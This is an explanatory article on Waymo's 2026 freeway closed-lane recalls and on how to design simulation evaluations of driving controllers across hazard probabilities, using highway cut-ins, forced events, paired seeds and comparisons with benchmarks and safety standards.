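Waymo increased its exposure to freeway construction in November 2025, when it began offering passengers freeway trips in California. By the following autumn, its cars were driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The first failures in the official record occurred in April 2026, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo described these failures in a filing to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

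According to the filing, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles what happens when a controller's penalties are badly balanced and it avoids one danger by driving into another. However, the filing does not explain how the system acquired those priorities, so it provides no evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible.

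Waymo restricted freeway driving and had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a closure. Remote assistance again depends on shared staff, who would be under most pressure if several cars entered a closure at once.

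Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The table combines the filing with later figures from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries into closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 |
| 19 April | 5 |
| 18 May | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 |
| 9 November | 3 |

The eight entries in the fourth row presumably include three on 5 November, when cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

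On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the ban will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

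On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. By the end of the month it had no permanent fix for closed freeway lanes and was keeping driverless cars off freeways. This reduces the probability of encountering a closed freeway lane to zero but does not make the cars better at handling one. Passengers also lose their freeway trips, which a collision rate would not measure.

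The other recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then collided with something after the officer was temporarily obstructed. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A single cause can make several unusual events frequent at once. In a power failure, for example, traffic lights go dark and police direct traffic by hand at the junctions, as they did in San Francisco.

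### How the average can still be good

Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

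Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Human drivers would then have had about 841/0.82 = 1,026 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Over the 271 million miles reported in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), that is about 3.8 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo.

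With several kinds of hazardous event, the collision rate is a sum:

collision rate = r₀ + p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Here r₀ is the crash rate in ordinary driving, and each later term covers one kind of event. If p is small, even a large c adds little to the total.

For example, suppose an event occurs once every 5 million miles, and that it leads to an injury crash half the time for Waymo's cars but only one time in 20 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, the event would occur about 54 times and cause about 27 of Waymo's 185 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have about 3 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars would be ten times as likely as human drivers to have an injury crash in that situation, but would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

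If the event became ten times as common, it would cause about 270 injury crashes among Waymo's cars and 27 among human drivers. Waymo's total would rise to about 430 and the human total to about 1,050, so Waymo's cars would have 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, down from 82% fewer. This assumes that c stays the same, which may be optimistic when events happen together, as the power failure shows.

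The 13 closed-lane incidents in April and May, within the period Waymo analysed, would have had even less effect on the average. If every one had injured someone, the total would have risen from about 185 to 198 and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Waymo's average and the DMV's decision are therefore compatible. The DMV was responding to cars that repeatedly entered places where people were working, and a crash at freeway speed there could be severe.

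Crash and injury counts also leave out most of what went wrong with driverless cars in San Francisco, such as cars stopping in junctions and blocking traffic behind them.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two analyses cover different distances and may count different crashes. Results may also vary by city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

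### Failures without a count of encounters

The cars had 13 closed-lane incidents before the June update and 11 after it. These counts don't show whether the update helped unless we also know how many closures the cars encountered, which is rarely public. If the cars passed 1,000 closures before the update, their failure rate was 1.3%. After the update, the rate would have fallen to 0.2% if they passed 5,000 closures, but risen to 2.2% if they passed only 500.

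Even the date the cars returned to freeways is uncertain. Waymo's filing gives 25 June, but Sataua says freeway rides gradually resumed from late July. Both could be correct if the cars first drove without passengers. The miles driven between those dates would affect any estimate of how well the update worked.

Cars with the same software may also fail together. Three-quarters of the 24 reported entries happened on four days, assuming the autumn total includes the three near Burlingame. Suppose 100 cars pass ten closures, ten cars at each, and all ten cars fail at one closure with a confusing layout. The failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points if the cars are treated as independent. But there were in effect only ten independent trials, so the standard error is about 9.5 points. A larger fleet would record the same mistake more times, which adds little information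 about how many layouts would cause it.

School buses present a similar problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Nearly a year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. That is a reason for concern, but most of the encounters with school buses may also have happened after the fix. The number of buses a fleet meets can change a great deal from month to month, because schools close in summer and fleets grow.

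Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. An average over 271 million miles combines many versions of the system. The newest version may be better than that average in most situations but worse in one that an update accidentally affected.

The combined mileage is therefore much less informative about rare events than it appears. If a fleet met a particular hazard once every 10 million miles, 271 million miles would contain about 27 encounters, or three for each of nine software versions if divided equally. A version that handled all three safely could still fail in well over half of such encounters. The forced-event tests described in the previous section, run on the current version, would provide far more evidence about that hazard than waiting for the fleet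 to meet it again.

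## How to design an evaluation across event probabilities

In simulation, unlike on public roads, a tester can fix the number of encounters and vary only how often they turn dangerous. Highway cut-ins are a good example because they are simple to script. The speeds, distances and results in this example are invented unless a source is named.

### Defining the cut-in

The test car drives in the left lane of a two-lane highway, with a desired speed of 110 km/h. Other cars drive in the right lane at 80 km/h, 160 metres apart. An *encounter* begins each time the test car comes within 20 metres of the next car in the right lane, and the event probability p is the chance that the right-lane car then cuts in. An episode ends after ten encounters, a collision or ten minutes.

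In a cut-in, the slower car starts to steer across the line when the gap is 20 metres, and one second later it is 30 centimetres into the test car's lane. If the test car has held its speed, the gap at that point is about 12 metres and the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. The slower car, which keeps a constant speed throughout, stays in that position for ten seconds and then moves back.

The script fixes the other car's behaviour but not the time to collision. A controller that slows down before overtaking therefore has more time to react when the other car cuts in, and it deserves credit for that. Recording the time to collision at each cut-in lets the tester distinguish cautious positioning from quick reactions.

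Slower driving also leads to fewer encounters. The test car starts a new encounter every 590 metres at 110 km/h and every 1,010 metres at 95 km/h. At 80 km/h, it never catches up with another vehicle. The tester therefore needs the number of encounters per kilometre as well as the number of collisions per encounter.

The test should include a car following the test car. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* points out that most cruise-control and emergency-braking systems respond mainly to the vehicle ahead, even though sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Without a car behind it, the test car could brake as hard as possible without risk.

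### Checking that a collision is avoidable

A collision that no driver could have avoided is weak evidence against a controller. EU rules for approving driverless vehicles contain a useful check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the EU has since amended, requires a vehicle to avoid hitting a road user who cuts in, on two conditions. The road user must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and the time to collision must be above a threshold when the road user is 30 centimetres into the lane. The published thresholds fit the formula

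threshold = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start braking and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For vehicles without standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 30 km/h, the threshold is 0.94 seconds. The scripted cut-in leaves 1.4 seconds, so the test car can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.6 metres per second squared.

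The tester should repeat this calculation with the simulated car's braking limit. If that limit is 3 metres per second squared, the threshold rises to 1.64 seconds, and a car that starts braking only once the other car is over the line would hit it.

A few cut-ins below the threshold are still worth running as a separate test of how much the controller reduces the severity of a crash. At a time to collision of 0.7 seconds, full braking would lower the impact speed from 30 km/h to about 18 km/h.

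Once the script is final, only p should change, because denser or more aggressive traffic would also make each cut-in harder to survive.

### The train-by-test grid

The tester uses eight event probabilities: 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Tests at 0 measure ordinary driving, and tests at 1 are stress tests. Each value after 0.001 is about three times the one before, so a few tests cover a wide range.

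The engineer trains controllers at p = 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3, using ten random seeds for each. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random events in its training. Testing all 30 controllers at all eight probabilities gives 240 combinations, or cells. At 1,000 episodes per cell, the evaluation requires 240,000 episodes, or about 12,800 hours of simulated driving.

The results for one controller across all eight probabilities form a fixed-policy sweep. Comparing the three training settings at one test probability shows which training mix suits a road with that probability. If training at 0.03 works best at almost every test probability, the engineer does not need a precise estimate of p. If the best setting changes with the test probability, better data on how often cut-ins happen would be valuable.

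The table shows what one cell would contain if every episode reached ten encounters and the controller hit 5% of the cars that cut in (c = 0.05).

| Event probability | Cut-ins per cell | Expected collisions | Chance of no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.003 | 30 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.03 | 300 | 15 | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | practically zero |
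| 0.3 | 3,000 | 150 | practically zero |

### Where forced events can replace full runs

The cells at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 take up 90,000 episodes and contain few collisions. The tester can replace them with one extra cell per controller, containing 1,000 cut-ins, in which exactly one randomly chosen encounter of the ten in each episode is a cut-in. To get the collision rate at each of the three low probabilities, the tester multiplies c from that cell by p and adds the crash rate measured at p = 0. This reduces the grid from 240 cells to 180 and makes the low-probability estimates much more precise.

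The shortcut works when p is low because cut-ins rarely interact. The next car also cuts in after only 1% of cut-ins at p = 0.01, but after 30% at p = 0.3, when the test car may still be recovering from the previous one. Full runs are therefore necessary at higher probabilities, and they also test the straight-line prediction there.

Suppose a controller hits 50 of 1,000 cars in the forced test. At p = 0.3, the predicted number of collisions is 150 per 10,000 encounters, but the full run has 210. The standard error is about 12 collisions from chance variation in the full run and about 21 from the uncertainty in c, which combine in quadrature to about 24. The excess of 60 collisions is 2.5 times the combined standard error, so closely spaced cut-ins are probably more dangerous than isolated ones.

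A controller with memory still needs to drive in traffic with the intended event probability p before each forced event. A single forced cut-in cannot reproduce the queues behind the test car, because they depend on how often the car brakes.

### Adding controllers for comparison

A retrained sweep needs controllers trained at each of the other five probabilities. With ten seeds each, that means 50 more controllers, each tested at the probability it trained on. If training worked perfectly, no other controller would do better at that probability on the score used in training. So if controllers trained at 0.03 do better on that score at p = 0.001 than controllers trained at 0.001, the training at 0.001 must have failed to find the best way to drive.

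Lack of training examples is a likely reason. In a million training encounters, a controller meets 1,000 cut-ins at p = 0.001 and 300,000 at p = 0.3. To check, the engineer can train another group of controllers with frequent cut-ins, using correction weights as *FIRE* does so that they still learn the values for p = 0.001. If this group does much better, the original controllers had too few examples.

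A rule-based driver is a fixed baseline for comparison. It could, for example, keep a 1.5-second gap and brake as soon as another car starts to cross the lane line. If it avoids all 1,000 forced cut-ins, the learned controllers could have avoided them too. The comparison should include speed, because a rule-based driver can be safe but slow. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several driving planners in unfamiliar cities. The rule-based planners had the fewest collisions but typically made less progress than in familiar cities.

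In a tenth of the encounters without a cut-in, the other car drifts towards the line and then stays in its lane. These harmless encounters test for needless braking, because a controller that has learned to brake at any sideways movement would do well on cut-ins but badly here.

The lookalikes should also appear in training, because the best reaction to a drift depends on p. At p = 0.3, 81% of drifts turn into cut-ins, so early braking makes sense, but at p = 0.003 only 3% do. A controller trained at p = 0.3 is therefore likely to brake too often on a road where cut-ins are rarer, even if its training went perfectly.

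### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Collisions per encounter and per 1,000 km, including crashes without a cut-in |
| Conditional collision probability | Share of cut-ins that end in a collision |
| Impact speed | Median and highest tenth of the speed differences at impact |
| Event-free speed | Mean speed during encounters without a cut-in or lookalike |
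| Needless braking | Share of lookalikes that cause braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| Throughput | Cars per hour leaving a lane full of cars that use the controller |

These measures require a record of every cut-in, which Yan and colleagues' highway results lack.

Event-free speed shows how much time the controller loses to caution when no hazardous event occurs. Average speed over the whole episode combines the effects of this caution and necessary braking. At p = 1, even a perfect driver spends about a third of the time behind cars that have cut in.

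One test car has little effect on a highway's throughput, so measuring throughput requires a separate simulation. The tester fills the left lane with cars driven by copies of the controller, keeps more cars waiting to enter than the lane can take, and counts how many leave per hour. A few values of p are enough, such as 0, 0.03 and 0.3.

This test is too short to measure how often a good system brakes needlessly. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give an example target of at most one false emergency stop at high speed per 10,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 30,000 hours without a false stop, and one cell contains about 53 hours. Testers can still use the lookalikes to rank controllers. To test the target itself, Topan and colleagues suggest replaying recorded sensor data, which needs far fewer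 resources than a full simulation because the tester only checks whether the brakes would trigger.

### Uncertainty between training runs

Controllers trained the same way can drive differently, so the error bar for a training method should reflect the variation across the ten seeds. If c averages 0.05 across the ten controllers trained at p = 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average is 0.036 to 0.064.

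Pooling all 10,000 forced cut-ins, as if they came from one controller, instead gives an interval of 0.046 to 0.054, which is less than a third as wide and describes only these ten controllers. More test episodes would not solve the problem, because the number of trained controllers limits the precision. Plotting all ten curves along with the average also shows whether one controller fails far more often than the others.

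Ten seeds can still be too few. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) used ten seeds to compare methods for controlling simulated robots under changes such as extra weight or less friction. They scaled the scores so that a standard method scored 0 and a method trained for the worst case scored 1. When the task was to make a humanoid stand up, the reported spreads were 2.27 and 3.32, far larger than the difference between the methods. Zouitine and colleagues warn that such high variance often prevents statistical conclusions.

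### Paired random seeds

*Paired seeds* remove much of the noise that comes from one controller meeting harder cut-ins than another. The simulator assigns each encounter a random number between 0 and 1, and the other car cuts in if the number is below the event probability p. All controllers get the same numbers, so they face the same cut-ins. Every cut-in at p = 0.01 also occurs at p = 0.03, which makes the curves smoother.

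Suppose controller A hits 60 of 1,000 cars that cut in and controller B hits 40. If the controllers faced different cut-ins, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.97 points, and chance could still explain it. If they faced the same cut-ins, and 35 cars were hit by both controllers, 25 only by A and 5 only by B, the standard error would fall to 0.54 points. The difference would then be 3.7 times its standard error.

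The simulator should tie each random number to a numbered encounter so that every controller faces the same cut-ins. If it draws numbers from a single list as needed, one extra draw shifts all the later ones and the cut-ins no longer match. Separate lists for the traffic, the cut-ins and the controller's own random choices prevent this. The pairing between controllers weakens later in an episode, as the other cars react to each controller, and it does not reduce the differences between training runs.

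### Finding the crossover

A crossover probability needs a score that combines delay and danger. Suppose controllers trained at p = 0.3 take 0.5 seconds longer per encounter than those trained at 0.003, but their c is 0.02 instead of 0.12. With a safety penalty L of 1,000 seconds per collision, the two groups have the same cost at

p* = 0.5 / (0.10 × 1,000) = 0.005

The cautious controllers are better above this value. With L = 10,000, the crossover would be 0.0005, below the lowest non-zero probability in the grid. The tester should therefore report the crossover for several penalties.

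The result is also sensitive to errors in both differences. If the extra time could be from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and the reduction in c from 0.05 to 0.15, p* could lie between 0.0027 and 0.012. The tester can estimate this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing ten controllers at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculating the crossover. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Some draws may have no crossover within the tested range, and the tester should report how many.

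### Why one averaged score misleads

Averaging over the eight probabilities makes a strong assumption about how often cut-ins happen. The eight values average 0.18, so if costs are linear in p, the averaged score equals the cost on a road where 18% of encounters turn into cut-ins. The cautious controllers would win by 17.5 seconds per encounter on that road, but lose by 0.4 seconds on a road with p = 0.001.

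*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports such a reversal for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. Its overall score is a weighted sum of ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness.

| Controller | Ordinary scenarios | Safety-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |

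SAC had the best score in ordinary scenarios and the worst in safety-critical ones. If the overall score weights each scenario type by how often it occurs, PPO overtakes SAC once about 10% of scenarios are safety-critical. Weighting the two types equally would put PPO well ahead and hide SAC's slight advantage when safety-critical scenarios are rare. The 10% figure also assumes particular weights for the ten measures in each score, and a different weight on collisions would change it.

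Zouitine and colleagues found a similar conflict between averages and worst cases. They tested each method on an evenly spaced grid of robot weights and friction levels. RARL, which trains against an adversary that pushes the robot, scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average, on a scale where the standard method scores 0. RARL therefore ranks above or below the standard method depending on whether the tester uses the worst case or the average.

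### Clustered events and changing rates

The main grid spreads cut-ins evenly, but real ones may cluster, for example where a lane closes. To test the effect of clustering, the tester can set p to 0.3 in a tenth of the episodes and to 0 in the rest, which keeps the average at 0.03.

If the controller carries no information between episodes, the effect of clustering can be calculated from the existing grid results. In the forced-event example, the controller had 210 collisions per 10,000 encounters at p = 0.3. Clustering would therefore give 21 collisions per 10,000 encounters overall, 40% more than the 15 expected from isolated cut-ins at the same average event probability. New runs are necessary when clusters form within an episode or the controller retains information about earlier traffic.

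Changing p during a run tests whether a controller adapts. The tester extends an episode to 100 encounters, raises p from 0.003 to 0.3 halfway through, and counts how many encounters after that it takes for speed and c to settle at new values. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.003 instead shows how long the controller stays slow after cut-ins become rare. A controller without memory should respond the same way before and after the change, apart from the effect of closely spaced cut-ins.

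To test the controller on unfamiliar events, the engineer leaves some types out of training, such as debris in the lane or a car ahead that swerves to reveal a stationary vehicle. Both resemble situations that the European Commission's regulation lists for developing test scenarios. The tester forces each type once per episode, checks that it is avoidable and reports its c separately, because combining these results with those for cut-ins would hide the difference between the controller's responses to familiar and unfamiliar events.

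### How existing benchmarks compare

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design, although its tasks involve robots instead of road traffic. The software can disturb a robot's observations, movements or surroundings. Users can choose how often disturbances occur, either at fixed intervals or at random, and whether they occur during training, testing or both.

Gu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot controlled by PPO, adding disturbances of the same strength every 50 or every 100 steps. Rewards fell more when the disturbances came every 50 steps. In another experiment, they kept the interval at 50 steps and varied the strength, which separates the effect of frequency from that of severity. Two frequencies are too few to show the shape of the curve relating reward to frequency or to locate a crossover. Regular intervals could also let a controller with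 memory anticipate the next disturbance, so random timing is better for testing hazards.

Gu and colleagues also include changing conditions. In one setting, gravity varies in a smooth wave between its normal strength and twice that. A method designed for changing conditions did significantly worse there than in a stable environment.

Canevaro and colleagues' benchmark uses realistic traffic and varies the size of errors in the car's steering and acceleration, but it does not control the probability of a hazard. A planner trained with PPO lost at most 8% of its score under the strongest errors, while planners trained to imitate human driving lost up to 76% in unfamiliar cities. These figures come from different tests, so they do not measure the gap between the two approaches. The comparison also included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so its advantage could come from its particular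 design.

The steering and acceleration tests also show how hard it is to change one property at a time. Canevaro and colleagues compared errors that are independent at each step with errors that persist for about half a second, using the same three noise settings for both. But their formula gives the persistent errors only half the standard deviation of the independent ones, so the comparison changes the size of the errors as well as their timing. A test of clustered cut-ins should avoid this by keeping the average p and the severity fixed.

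For *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues generated 3,140 dangerous scenarios and kept the 2,352 that caused collisions for at least two of their four basic controllers. This selection makes testing efficient, but the resulting collision rates of 60% to 83% do not estimate c for a defined event. It would also make a controller that failed where the others succeeded look safer than it is, because it removes those scenarios.

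Evaluations across event probabilities need at least a common definition of the event and its unit of exposure. Researchers struggle to compare results even when event frequency doesn't change. *ControlledShifts* (2026) proposes a shared set of tests for software that predicts where other road users will go, because that field has no common basis for measuring robustness.

### How safety standards compare

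International standards organise testing around scenarios. According to BSI, *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (June 2025), the British edition of ISO 34505, covers how to evaluate test cases by criteria such as the frequency, criticality and complexity of a scenario. Frequency is thus a property of each test case, whereas the protocol for cut-ins tests the same controller at several frequencies.

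A related standard provides a framework for evaluating safety on limited-access highways, where the cut-in example takes place. According to BSI, the standard does not cover traffic-flow efficiency, so an engineer who follows it would still need other tests to find out whether a safe car delays the traffic behind it.

Regulators have also moved towards broader evidence. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new approval regulation as number 185. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and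 road trials, and then monitor the vehicles in use.

The UN rules leave much of the test design to manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a company's safety management, monitoring and *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results at different event probabilities could be part of that evidence, although the rules do not appear to require them.

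The rule-based comparison also has a practical use in applying the requirement to match a competent driver. In May 2026, the UK proposed clarifying in the official guidance that manufacturers could apply this requirement in different ways, including comparison with a reference driver (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Testing the reference driver on the same cut-ins as the learned controller would make that comparison precise.

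### Is a high event probability unrealistic?

Testing at p = 0.3 produces enough dangerous cut-ins to measure the controller's response. No highway has dangerous cut-ins in 30% of encounters, so the collision rate measured at this setting is not a forecast for a real road. To estimate real-world risk, the tester weights the controller's response to each kind of cut-in by how often that kind happens in real traffic.

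The table applies this to cut-ins of three severities.

| Time to collision | Cut-ins per million km | c | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 s | 500 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 s | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The total is 6 collisions per million kilometres, and more than half of them come from the two milder kinds of cut-in. A tester who ran only the most severe kind would miss those collisions. The mildest kind also needs the most runs, since even 50,000 forced cut-ins would produce only about ten collisions.

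*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* uses recorded human driving to estimate how often hazards occur, treating braking of at least 2 metres per second squared as the sign of a hazard. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast, steady driving to braking on the road between intersections. A lower braking threshold would count more events as hazards, most of them mild. The definition used to count events on the road therefore has to match the simulator's. For example, if a fleet counted every lane change ahead of its cars as a cut-in and the tester multiplied that number by a c of 0.05, the estimated risk would be far too high.

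The field data must also come from the roads where the cars will drive. Topan and colleagues note that data with too many highway miles cannot support conclusions about urban intersections. They also warn that risk can be concentrated in one group even when the average is acceptable. In the cut-in example, most collisions might involve motorcycles, so the tester should calculate c for each type of vehicle before combining the results.

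Part of the objection still holds at the top of the range. Results at p = 1 are useful as a stress test, but the c used for weighting should come from isolated cut-ins in otherwise normal traffic. Weighting also cannot correct for an unrealistic simulator. To check the simulator's realism, Topan and colleagues recommend re-running a recorded drive in simulation with the same software and inputs, then comparing the result with what happened on the road.
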